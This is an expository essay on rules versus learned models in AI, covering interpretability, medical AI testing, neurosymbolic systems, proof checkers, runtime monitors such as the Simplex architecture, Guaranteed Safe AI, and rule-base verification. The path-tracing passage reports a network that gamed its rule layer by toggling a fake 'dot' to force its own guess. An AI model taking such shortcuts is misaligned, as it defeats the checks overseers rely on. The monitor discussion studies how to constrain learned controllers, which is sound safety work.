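Even where people can state what they know, building it into a program may be a mistake. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a leading machine learning researcher, claims that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. Sutton argues that the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning with more computation.

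Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available to any method that can use it.

His examples are well chosen. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition in which statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the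 human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once wrote programs that searched for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced those methods with neural networks.

Ten years before Sutton wrote, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, described a similar pattern in language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Early translation programs used elaborate rules to connect the grammar of one language to that of another. By 2009, the successful ones mostly looked up phrases in huge memorised tables. Their designers added a general rule only where it worked better than memorising, as it did for dates and numbers. More data could also improve results without a change of algorithm. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands to choose from and quite well with millions. By contrast, a project to encode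 a chemistry textbook in formal logic cost $10,000 a page. Neural networks have since replaced the phrase tables too, much as Sutton would have predicted.

Choosing rules because they are readable, and so easier to trust, gives up more performance every year, because learned models improve and the rules don't. The size of the difference on any particular task has to be measured.

But Sutton's examples have features that make learning easier. A chess or Go program can play as many games as the computing budget allows, and the result of each game is always known. Halevy and colleagues point out that translation and transcription are also favourable cases, because people do both every day for their own reasons and leave behind enormous numbers of examples. Other language tasks need skilled people to label examples by hand, which is slow and expensive, and the experts often disagree. Much of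 medicine has similar problems, or worse ones. Rare diseases supply few cases, and the outcome depends on the treatment as well as the illness. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the lesson stops applying, and so far nobody has a good answer.

Sutton also concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a hospital choosing a system this year may reasonably prefer the program that works now. More importantly, his essay is about which methods perform best, and it doesn't cover how to tell when the best-performing program is wrong. That matters far more in a hospital than in chess.

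### What a label does

Supporters of rules can accept all this and still say that a readable system is safer. In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, argued that such systems are much less readable than they look. His target was the common belief that models built from logic, probability or cause and effect are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. The argument goes like this:

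1. Take a small causal model of a slippery pavement. The season affects how likely rain is and how much people use their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anyone can follow this.
2. The calculations never use the words. With the same mathematics and new names, the model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
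3. If a programmer replaces every name with a random string, the model gives the same outputs as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.
4. The clarity therefore came from the names. Nothing in the model ensures that the node called "rain" tracks rain.
5. Interpreting a neural network means finding out what its internal quantities track in the world, such as a part that responds reliably to trees. Checking whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees is the same problem, and the label does nothing to solve it.

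Wentworth even thinks the success of neural networks may be lucky in one respect. Everyone knows they don't understand a mass of unlabelled numbers, but a familiar word on a node can persuade people that they understand the node when they haven't checked.

This criticism applies to MYCIN. Renaming every term in the streptococcus rule would not have changed how the inference engine chained through it. MYCIN's "certainty" label was misleading on the *Pseudomonas* rule, where the factor partly measured danger.

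The most direct objection from readers of Wentworth's essay was that people who build a model by hand also decide how its terms connect to the world. A program can take "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. In MYCIN, a physician supplied the answer "round" from a laboratory report. These connections can fail, but an engineer can look up how each one is meant to work and repair it. When a network is trained, nobody writes down meanings for an engineer to look up.

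Wentworth partly agreed. He said that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He accepted that the problem is much worse in algorithm-generated systems of the same size. One reader replied that he had then given up the claim that neural networks are no less interpretable. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison requires both systems to solve the same problem. People cannot hand-write a logical model that does everything deep learning does, so an algorithm would have to generate that model too, and its nodes would not come with reliable labels.

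Readers also disagreed about size. Some accepted that a probabilistic model and a neural network of equal size might be about equally hard to interpret, but expected the probabilistic model to need far fewer parts for the same job. That would make it easier to understand if it needed five parameters and the network needed 5,000, but nobody would understand either if they needed a trillion and a quadrillion. Others pointed out that people wrote, and can work with, large programs that may be too complex for any one person to grasp, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software.

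Part of the dispute was about what "interpretable" means. One reader imagined a bad, hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. He called it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in an autumn wood. Wentworth would not call it interpretable, because it detects green pixels rather than trees. The reader's definition is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, since users who read a detector's code mostly want to know in advance where it will fail.

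Wentworth's argument is mainly a reason to check the labels when an expert system is narrow, its rules are written by hand, and a person supplies the facts. It is a much stronger objection to the hope that people could turn a very large learned model into labelled rules and then trust the labels.

Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separates several meanings:

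- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- People understand the training algorithm well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a single answer.
- The model comes with some explanation after the fact, such as a sentence of text or a similar past case.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Like Rudin, he accepts that a model too big to read as a whole may still reach any one answer by a short path. Even a simple weighted formula can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity,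 because people in these groups differ from others in both flu risk and vaccination rate.

Lipton only partly supports relying on testing. He says that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. But he thinks people ask for interpretability when a model that tests well may still give poor results in the world. For example, a credit score can predict repayment well in tests on old records but become less reliable once borrowers learn to raise it by requesting higher credit limits, which does not improve their ability to repay.

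### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Physicians have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works. Physicians also make judgements about individual patients that neither they nor their colleagues can fully explain.

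London's stronger evidence concerns explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. Another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, and the organisers stopped it early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a rationale. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, measured results deserve more weight than explanations. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because any loss of accuracy harms patients.

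London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk. He thinks the model was accurate for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake was using it for a different decision. He would have tested it on the decision the hospital faced instead of correcting the one weight that looked wrong.

That is true, but reading a model can also reveal which test its makers forgot to run, as it did here.

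The comparison with aspirin is also weak because good evidence for a drug comes from trials that measure patients' outcomes, while the evidence for a medical AI system is often only its accuracy on stored records. Better diagnoses do not automatically make patients healthier, because a physician has to act on them. Defenders of readable models point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well, and say this is more likely when people can't see how the program works. A readable model could then save more lives than a somewhat more accurate one, because physicians would be more likely to use it properly.

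Some philosophers of medicine prefer to keep the opaque model and attach an approximate explanation, a compromise that Rudin rejects. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make physicians and AI more accurate as a team. Whether physicians do better with a readable model, an opaque model with an explanation, or an opaque model alone is an empirical question, so London's insistence on measurement applies to readable models too.

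### What the tests would have to show

Anyone who asks people to trust an opaque model because of its results has to produce those results, using test cases that resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Dermatology* found that a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks on the skin next to harmless moles. A test set without ink marks could not have revealed this problem, however many photographs it contained.

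London proposes that regulators approve a model for named tasks only, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers would test the model on data from several different settings and look for the conditions under which it stops being accurate. Before routine use, they would compare it with standard care in trials that follow patients forward in time. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards as their patients and practices changed.

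There also have to be enough cases. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

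*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A clinic that saw 50 suitable patients a day would need roughly 164 years to run three million trials. If a single failure occurred, the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same one-in-a-million claim.

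The trials must also be independent. Repeated scans of one patient do not count as separate trials, and neither do lightly reworded versions of the same question. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Many decisions don't require a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a million. If physicians get a diagnosis wrong 15% of the time and a model gets it wrong 10% of the time, testing each on about 700 separate cases gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing is therefore a practical way to show that a model beats current practice at a common task, but a very poor way to show that a disaster will almost never happen. The rule of three applies equally to expert systems, whose makers need the three million trials unless they have other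 evidence that the rules are correct.

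## The case for combining learned models with rules

Almost nobody can run three million trials, so a third school of thought tries to make them unnecessary for the most important part of a system. Its supporters use learned models for tasks that rules handle badly, such as reading a scan or spotting a promising approach to a problem, and keep explicit logic where someone wants a guarantee. A program that checks a model may be small enough to verify even when the model is too large.

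Companies are investing in combining learned models with rules, especially in mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks they are doing so because they see a combination of machine learning's insights and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

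The broad term "neurosymbolic" describes any system that joins a learned model to symbolic rules or logical reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe a well-known classification with six types, from ordinary neural networks to a complete fusion that the classification's author said nobody had achieved. They add that the field has not settled on a classification. For someone deciding whether to trust a system, it is more useful to know where the rules are applied and what they can block than which type the system is.

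### A language model translates and a solver answers

Language models read ordinary English well but can slip during a long deduction. Logic solvers deduce reliably but need their input in formal notation. Joining them works like this:

1. A user writes: "Patients who take warfarin need regular blood tests. Mrs Hall does not take warfarin. Does she need regular blood tests?"
2. The language model rewrites this as formulas: for any patient *x*, takes-warfarin(*x*) → needs-tests(*x*), and not takes-warfarin(Hall). The question becomes whether needs-tests(Hall) follows.
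3. The solver searches for a proof that she needs the tests and for a proof that she doesn't. Neither exists, so the program reports that the information does not settle the question.

This is correct, since Mrs Hall might need blood tests for some other reason. But suppose the language model had written "if and only if" where the user meant "if", a distinction people often blur in speech. The solver would then prove that Mrs Hall does not need the tests. Every step would be valid, but the proof would rest on a rule the user did not intend.

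If the solver is correct, this arrangement guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas express what the user meant or that what the user wrote was true. A solver will catch a badly formed formula, but a mistranslation is usually well formed, so the solver will accept it. The valid proof may even make the error harder to notice, because a reader who checks the trace will find nothing wrong with it.

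One remedy is to translate into a more restricted language. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe an engineering system that their company, MSBAI, built this way. Its language models turn a user's request into records with stated types, units and physical limits, and a rules program can then reject a value in the wrong unit or outside the permitted range. The rules program would not catch an altitude recorded as 3,000 metres when the user had asked for 30,000 feet, if both were in range.

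Another remedy is to translate the formulas back into English, as MYCIN did with its rules, and ask the user to confirm them. A user can check two formulas about warfarin in a few seconds, but a hospital's full treatment protocol might need hundreds of formulas.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

Many problems have solutions that are harder to find than to check. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes only one multiplication, and the confirmation is just as good whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. For such problems, a learned model can generate candidates while a symbolic program tests each one against written conditions. If a candidate fails, the model tries again, and the system outputs only candidates that pass.

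Mathematical proof is the purest example of combining learned models with rules. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

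Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A human referee can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean rejects any proof with a step that does not follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

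The developer's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of check. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts persuaded the company that one attempt it had been confident in was wrong, after which it thought at least five of the others were probably correct.

If Lean's own checking program is sound, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it matches the claim in the English manuscript. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless statement that uses this subtraction may be easy to prove and mean something quite different from what a mathematician would assume. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of the field, uses the term "semantic review" for the human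 work of checking that a formal statement matches the intended one. This is a milder form of the translation problem, since people have to check only the definitions and the final statement and can leave the proof to the computer.

The checker also doesn't guarantee how many good answers will get through. Formalising a proof can take enormous work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites a conjecture by Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model resolved. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

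But models are taking over this work too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's model formalised all ten arguments itself. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. The share of results without a formal proof could therefore shrink quickly.

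Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because the conditions for a correct proof are exact and complete. Nobody has such conditions for a good hospital discharge plan. A checker could confirm that every dose is below its maximum and that no two drugs are listed as a dangerous combination, and still accept a plan that is wrong for the patient.

In engineering, the check may be a trusted simulation instead of a proof. In one example from Grosvenor and colleagues, their learned model gave a set of airflow-simulation settings a 90% chance of working, but the calculation diverged when the simulation program ran them. Running the simulation meant that the system did not have to depend on the prediction. The reliability of this check is still limited by how accurately the simulation models the physics.

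### A monitor overrides a controller

Rejecting a proof only wastes time, but a car keeps moving after a checker rejects a steering command, so the checker needs a safe alternative. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that provides one, called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify but that performs less well. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't recover.

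Most of the difficulty is in switching to the simple controller early enough. Suppose a learned model is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s².

1. From a speed *v*, braking at a rate *b*, the car needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. Here that is 400/10 = 40 metres.
2. The monitor checks ten times a second. Between two checks, the learned controller might accelerate at up to 3 m/s², which would take the car 2.0 metres further on and raise its speed to 20.3 m/s.
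3. From 20.3 m/s, the car needs 41.2 metres to stop.
4. The monitor must therefore take over whenever the wall is less than 43.2 metres away. A monitor that waited until 40 metres would be too late.

The car will stop short of the wall however badly the learned controller behaves. Engineers like the design because they can establish this without understanding the controller or testing it three million times. But the guarantee covers only the limit that somebody wrote down, so the car might still drive into a ditch or never reach its destination.

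The guarantee also depends on the assumptions in the calculation. On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2 m/s², and it would need 100 metres to stop. An engineer could assume ice at all times, but then the monitor would take control 105 metres from the wall even on a dry day, and the car would spend much more of its time under the simple controller. A monitor reduces performance largely because of such caution.

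Grosvenor and colleagues advise against relying on a learned model to hand over control when its own confidence drops, because that confidence is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, where an independent check matters most. They argue that guidance in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power is converging on independent monitors for learned components, but admit that the guidance documents range from research papers to a proposed rule and do not form a single certification regime.

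### How combined systems have performed in tests

In all three arrangements, the model and the rules are separate programs. Developers can also build the rules into the training process. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes systems more dependable as well as more accurate, using Scallop, a logic programming language that works with neural networks.

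One of their tasks was to add up handwritten digits. The neural network assigns a probability to every digit each image might show, and a short program does the addition. Say the network gives the first image a 0.8 chance of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second a 0.9 chance of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9. The probability that the sum is 7 is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A sum of 12 can arise as 3 + 9 or 8 + 4, so its probability is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and 17 gets the remaining 0.02. If the correct sum is 7, training adjusts the network to make 7 more probable, so the individual digits don't need labels. To save time, Scallop counts only the *k* most probable ways of reaching each answer, where *k* is set by the developer.

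The comparison models had the same kind of image-reading network, but also learned the reasoning step from data. Richards and colleagues attacked both kinds of model with tiny input changes chosen to cause errors, and measured the share of its accuracy that each model lost. The ranges below cover different settings of *k*.

| Task | Accuracy, neural only | Accuracy, with rules | Accuracy lost under attack, neural only | Accuracy lost under attack, with rules |
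|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Recognise objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Trace paths between dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |
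| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |

Rules helped most in arithmetic, where people know the correct procedure exactly. The first row overstates their benefit, though. With two or three digits, the purely neural model was nearly as accurate as the combined one, and it did so badly with five digits partly because it had too few training examples of very large and very small sums. The second row is a fairer comparison because both models were accurate, and the model with rules was still much more robust to attack.

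Rules helped much less with recognition. In the photograph task, Richards and colleagues gave the system 11 concepts, such as whether an object is a form of transport and whether it has wheels, and rules for identifying the object from them. Accuracy fell by about six points. A rule that is true of aeroplanes may not hold in photographs of them, because an aeroplane in flight may have its wheels up. The speech models were easier to attack than the neural one, although the version with the largest *k* had the smallest gap in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers.

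The most revealing result came from path tracing, where the network was supposed to identify where the dots were and which were connected, and the rules would then work out the answer. When Richards and colleagues plotted those intermediate outputs, they found the network switching a single "dot" on or off in the same part of every image, whatever the picture showed. It had learned to guess the answer itself and use the dot to make the rules produce that guess. The system was about as accurate as the neural model, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, but under attack it lost almost all of that accuracy.

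This is close to what Wentworth warned about, since the label "dot" did not correspond to dots. The system's labelled parts did not prevent this shortcut, but the researchers could see it by comparing those parts with the image. All of these networks and benchmarks were small, so the differences may not be the same size in much larger models.

Grosvenor and colleagues report an ablation, an experiment in which developers remove one component of a system at a time. The system generates the grid of points on which a program simulates air flowing over an aircraft. With all its components, it made the grid fine enough to capture the thin layer of slowed air next to the aircraft on 98% of the surface. Without the symbolic constraints, that share fell to 85%. Both figures come from tests on 312 aircraft surfaces, averaged over three repetitions.

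The company describes this as a drop in "compliance", but the number measures the quality of a grid, not how often the system would have broken a safety limit. Removing either of two learned components lowered it more, by 23 points for one and 18 for the other. The results also come from the company's own earlier work with an older grid generator. They support the modest claim that both kinds of component were useful, but provide very little evidence about rare disasters.

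### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for combining learning with logic is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of powerful AI to show that a system is safe in the way that an engineer shows a bridge will hold, with a quantitative argument that other people can check. The plan has three parts:

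- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The proof may establish only that the chance of a violation is below some stated limit.

The car and the wall are a small example of this approach. The world model consists of the equation for stopping distance, the assumed braking rate and the greatest acceleration. The specification is that the car must not hit the wall, and the calculation that gave 43.2 metres is the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this approach to systems far too capable for anyone to test exhaustively. The AI could help build the world model and search for proofs, because people would not have to trust it if a separate program could check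 the result.

The plan is most vulnerable to gaps in its world model. A proof covers only the world as the model describes it, so a car proven safe can still slide into a wall if the model omits ice on the track. Sun (2026) points out in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that every model leaves things out, and that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction the model never contained. For a car on a test track, the missing details may be manageable. An AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates with strangers would need a model of human bodies and human behaviour, for which nobody has equations as good as those for a car's motion.

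Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be perfect. It can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing a range of braking rates, and the proof then has to hold for the whole range. They also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback if observations contradict the model.

Both measures are sensible, and the Simplex architecture already relies on something like the fallback. But a wider range makes the system more cautious, as happened when the monitor assumed ice in summer. A range also covers only the uncertainties somebody thought to include, so it would not help if a camera failed to detect the wall. The fallback may come too late, because the first observation that contradicts the model might be the accident itself.

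Writing the specification could be just as hard. "Do not harm the patient" is more difficult to express in mathematics than "do not hit the wall" because people disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is worth taking for a benefit.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. As of 2026, the individual parts of the plan look much stronger than the whole. Machine-checked mathematics shows that a learned model can produce long proofs that a small program can verify, but pure mathematics needs no model of the outside world. Grosvenor and colleagues propose a nuclear reactor controller in which validated physics would supply the world model and rules would reject any command predicted to push the fuel temperature past its limit, but they describe several of its mechanisms as research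 targets. A reactor is also a comparatively closed system with well-understood physics, so even complete success there would not address the problem of human behaviour.

### Rules as an interface

Sun thinks most of this debate puts the symbols in the wrong place. He argues that AI researchers needed explicit reasoning mainly because computers were too limited to represent the world in much detail. A traffic light, for example, reduces a complicated junction to one of three colours so that a driver can decide quickly. If every vehicle at the junction drove itself and tracked all the others, the vehicles might not need the light, but a pedestrian still would. Regulators would also still need explicit symbols, because they cannot write laws about the internal numbers of a neural network.

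On this view, symbolic methods are moving from the inside of AI systems to the interface between those systems and people. Specifications, contracts, monitors and regulations will matter more as models improve, even if the models do less and less explicit reasoning. Scaraggi and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that people and AI systems need a shared vocabulary of symbols to work together.

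Sun's essay contains no experiments, and it does not distinguish between two kinds of interface that deserve different amounts of trust. A monitor that can stop a car limits the car's behavior whatever the learned controller does, while an explanation does not. Sun accepts explanations that do not reproduce a model's internal computation, as long as they help people understand, predict and trust the model. Rudin objects to this kind of explanation.

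A shared vocabulary also does not ensure that people make better decisions. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experimental results in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Whether a safer design could compete

In the LessWrong forum post *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a user asked why people worried about AI did not put more effort into such designs. The user's example was HOUDINI, which assembles neural networks from readable program components, so that a person can at least follow how the components fit together. The user guessed that these systems might not be competitive enough, or would mean starting from scratch.

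In a reply about the competitive problem, one person argued that companies and investors have committed so much money to existing methods that a safer design would need someone with both the power and the motive to adopt it. They thought it would be very hard to build a general AI by a different route before the large laboratories build one. A small company might do better to show that its method worked, was safer and caused only a modest delay, and then persuade a large laboratory to use it.

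Another reply was that the real obstacle was the lack of any known neurosymbolic design that was *meaningfully* safer than deep learning. This person expected a design with strong safety guarantees that could lead to general AI to attract both funding and staff. The lack of such a design is a more damaging objection than a lack of money, and the results from Richards and colleagues do little to answer it, since adding rules made their systems more robust on some tasks and more fragile on others.

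Both objections apply mainly to replacing a model's internals. A proof checker or runtime monitor can work with whatever model is currently best, so its users do not need an alternative to deep learning to succeed. A better model makes a proof checker more useful because more of the model's proposals pass. However, people must be able to write down what they want checked and make sure those rules are correct.

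## Can a rule base be shown to be correct?

A computer can do some of the checking needed to make sure that rules are correct. Even a program without medical knowledge can detect that two medical rules contradict each other, because the contradiction shows in how the rules are written. Researchers began building such programs in the early 1980s, and *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) compares five of them.

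### Faults that show in the rules themselves

An imaginary library is enough to illustrate the main faults.

- Conflicting rules apply to the same case and give incompatible conclusions. Here, the case is a student who borrows a reference book.
  - If the borrower is a student, the loan lasts 14 days.
  - If the book is a reference book, the loan lasts one day.
- Redundant rules do the same work twice.
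  - If the borrower is a student and the book is a novel, the loan lasts 14 days.
  - If the book is a novel and the borrower is a student, the loan lasts 14 days.
- A subsumed rule adds conditions to a more general rule without changing its conclusion.
  - If the borrower is a student, the borrower may use the reading room.
  - If the borrower is a student and lives in the city, the borrower may use the reading room.
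- Circular rules depend on each other.
  - If the borrower holds a card, the borrower is a member.
  - If the borrower is a member, the borrower holds a card.
- An unreachable rule can never fire, often because of a spelling mistake elsewhere.
  - If the borrower teaches and has tenure, the borrower is a profesor.
  - If the borrower is a professor, the loan lasts 90 days.
- A missing rule leaves some case without an answer. Here, it is a medium-sized parcel.
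  - If the parcel is small, postage is £2.
  - If the parcel is large, postage is £5.

Preece and colleagues call these anomalies because they are symptoms of probable errors but are not always errors themselves. The circular rules do no harm if the engine can detect loops and the user can supply one of the two facts. A redundant rule may have no effect for years, until somebody updates one copy and overlooks the other.

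In a program like MYCIN, though, a redundant rule makes the result wrong immediately, because the engine counts the same evidence twice. Two copies of a rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 would give their conclusion a certainty factor of 0.84 instead of 0.6.

Somebody also has to tell the checking program a little about the world. Otherwise it will ask for a rule about pregnant men.

### The ONCOCIN checker

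The Stanford laboratory that produced MYCIN also built ONCOCIN, which advised physicians on treating cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. The plans had detailed rules on when to reduce the dose of each drug and by how much. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* a program they wrote to check those rules while the rule base was still growing. They first published the work in 1982, and Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that people generally believe the program was the first of its kind.

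ONCOCIN was easier to check than MYCIN. It had no certainty factors, and every rule stated its context, meaning the drug, drug combination or treatment plan it applied to. The checker used this in three steps:

1. It sorted the rules into sets that determined the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of the drug Cytoxan within a combination known as CVP.
2. For each set, it collected every condition that any of the rules mentioned and made a table of all the combinations of their values.
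3. It entered each rule's conclusion beside the combinations it covered, then flagged conflicts, redundant or subsumed rules, and combinations with no rule.

In the published example, somebody had just added one Cytoxan rule and deleted another. Three conditions mattered: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Of the eight possible combinations, the checker found two that no rule covered. It also found a pair of redundant rules and a pair that conflicted. For a missing rule, it could print the conditions in English and leave the dose blank for the cancer specialist to fill in.

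The tables could also handle numerical ranges. For example, one rule applied to white-cell counts from 1.5 up to but not including 2.0 (in thousands), and the table marked which end of the range was included. Mistakes at such boundaries are easy to make and hard to see in a list of rules.

Suwa and colleagues give no totals, but they say that regular runs of the checker found missing rules that the specialist had overlooked. The runs also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because somebody had given a rule the wrong context. One of the more useful results came when the checker proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. While discussing why, the team realised that several separate yes/no conditions were really different values of a single condition. The specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules.

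### From twelve combinations to a million

As an example, five invented rules set the dose of a drug according to whether the patient's blood counts are normal or low, whether the patient has had recent radiation, and whether the kidneys are normal, impaired or failing.

- Rule A: if the kidneys are failing, give none.
- Rule B: if blood counts are normal and the kidneys are normal, give the full dose.
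- Rule C: if blood counts are low and the kidneys are normal, give half.
- Rule D: if the kidneys are impaired and there was no recent radiation, give half.
- Rule E: if blood counts are low and there was recent radiation, give none.

Each rule looks sensible. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 kinds of patient:

| Blood counts | Recent radiation | Kidneys normal | Kidneys impaired | Kidneys failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
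| Normal | No | Full (B) | Half (D) | None (A) |
| Normal | Yes | Full (B) | No rule | None (A) |
| Low | No | Half (C) | Half (D) | None (A) |
| Low | Yes | Half (C) or none (E) | None (E) | None (A, E) |

No rule covers a patient with normal blood counts, recent radiation and impaired kidneys. For a patient with low counts, recent radiation and normal kidneys, two rules conflict: Rule C prescribes half the dose and Rule E prescribes none. The table shows both problems, but a physician has to decide what the doses should be.

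Each added yes/no finding doubles the number of combinations. Twenty findings give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which a modern computer can run through in about a second, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion and 60 give more than a billion billion. Human review becomes impractical with far fewer findings. If 1% of the million combinations had no rule, somebody would have to look through more than 10,000 gaps, many of them impossible cases such as pregnant men.

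ONCOCIN's contexts kept its tables small, but this doesn't work for every rule base. Preece and colleagues had two, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the value of the same item. Sorting the rules by the item they set would have left nearly all of them in one table.

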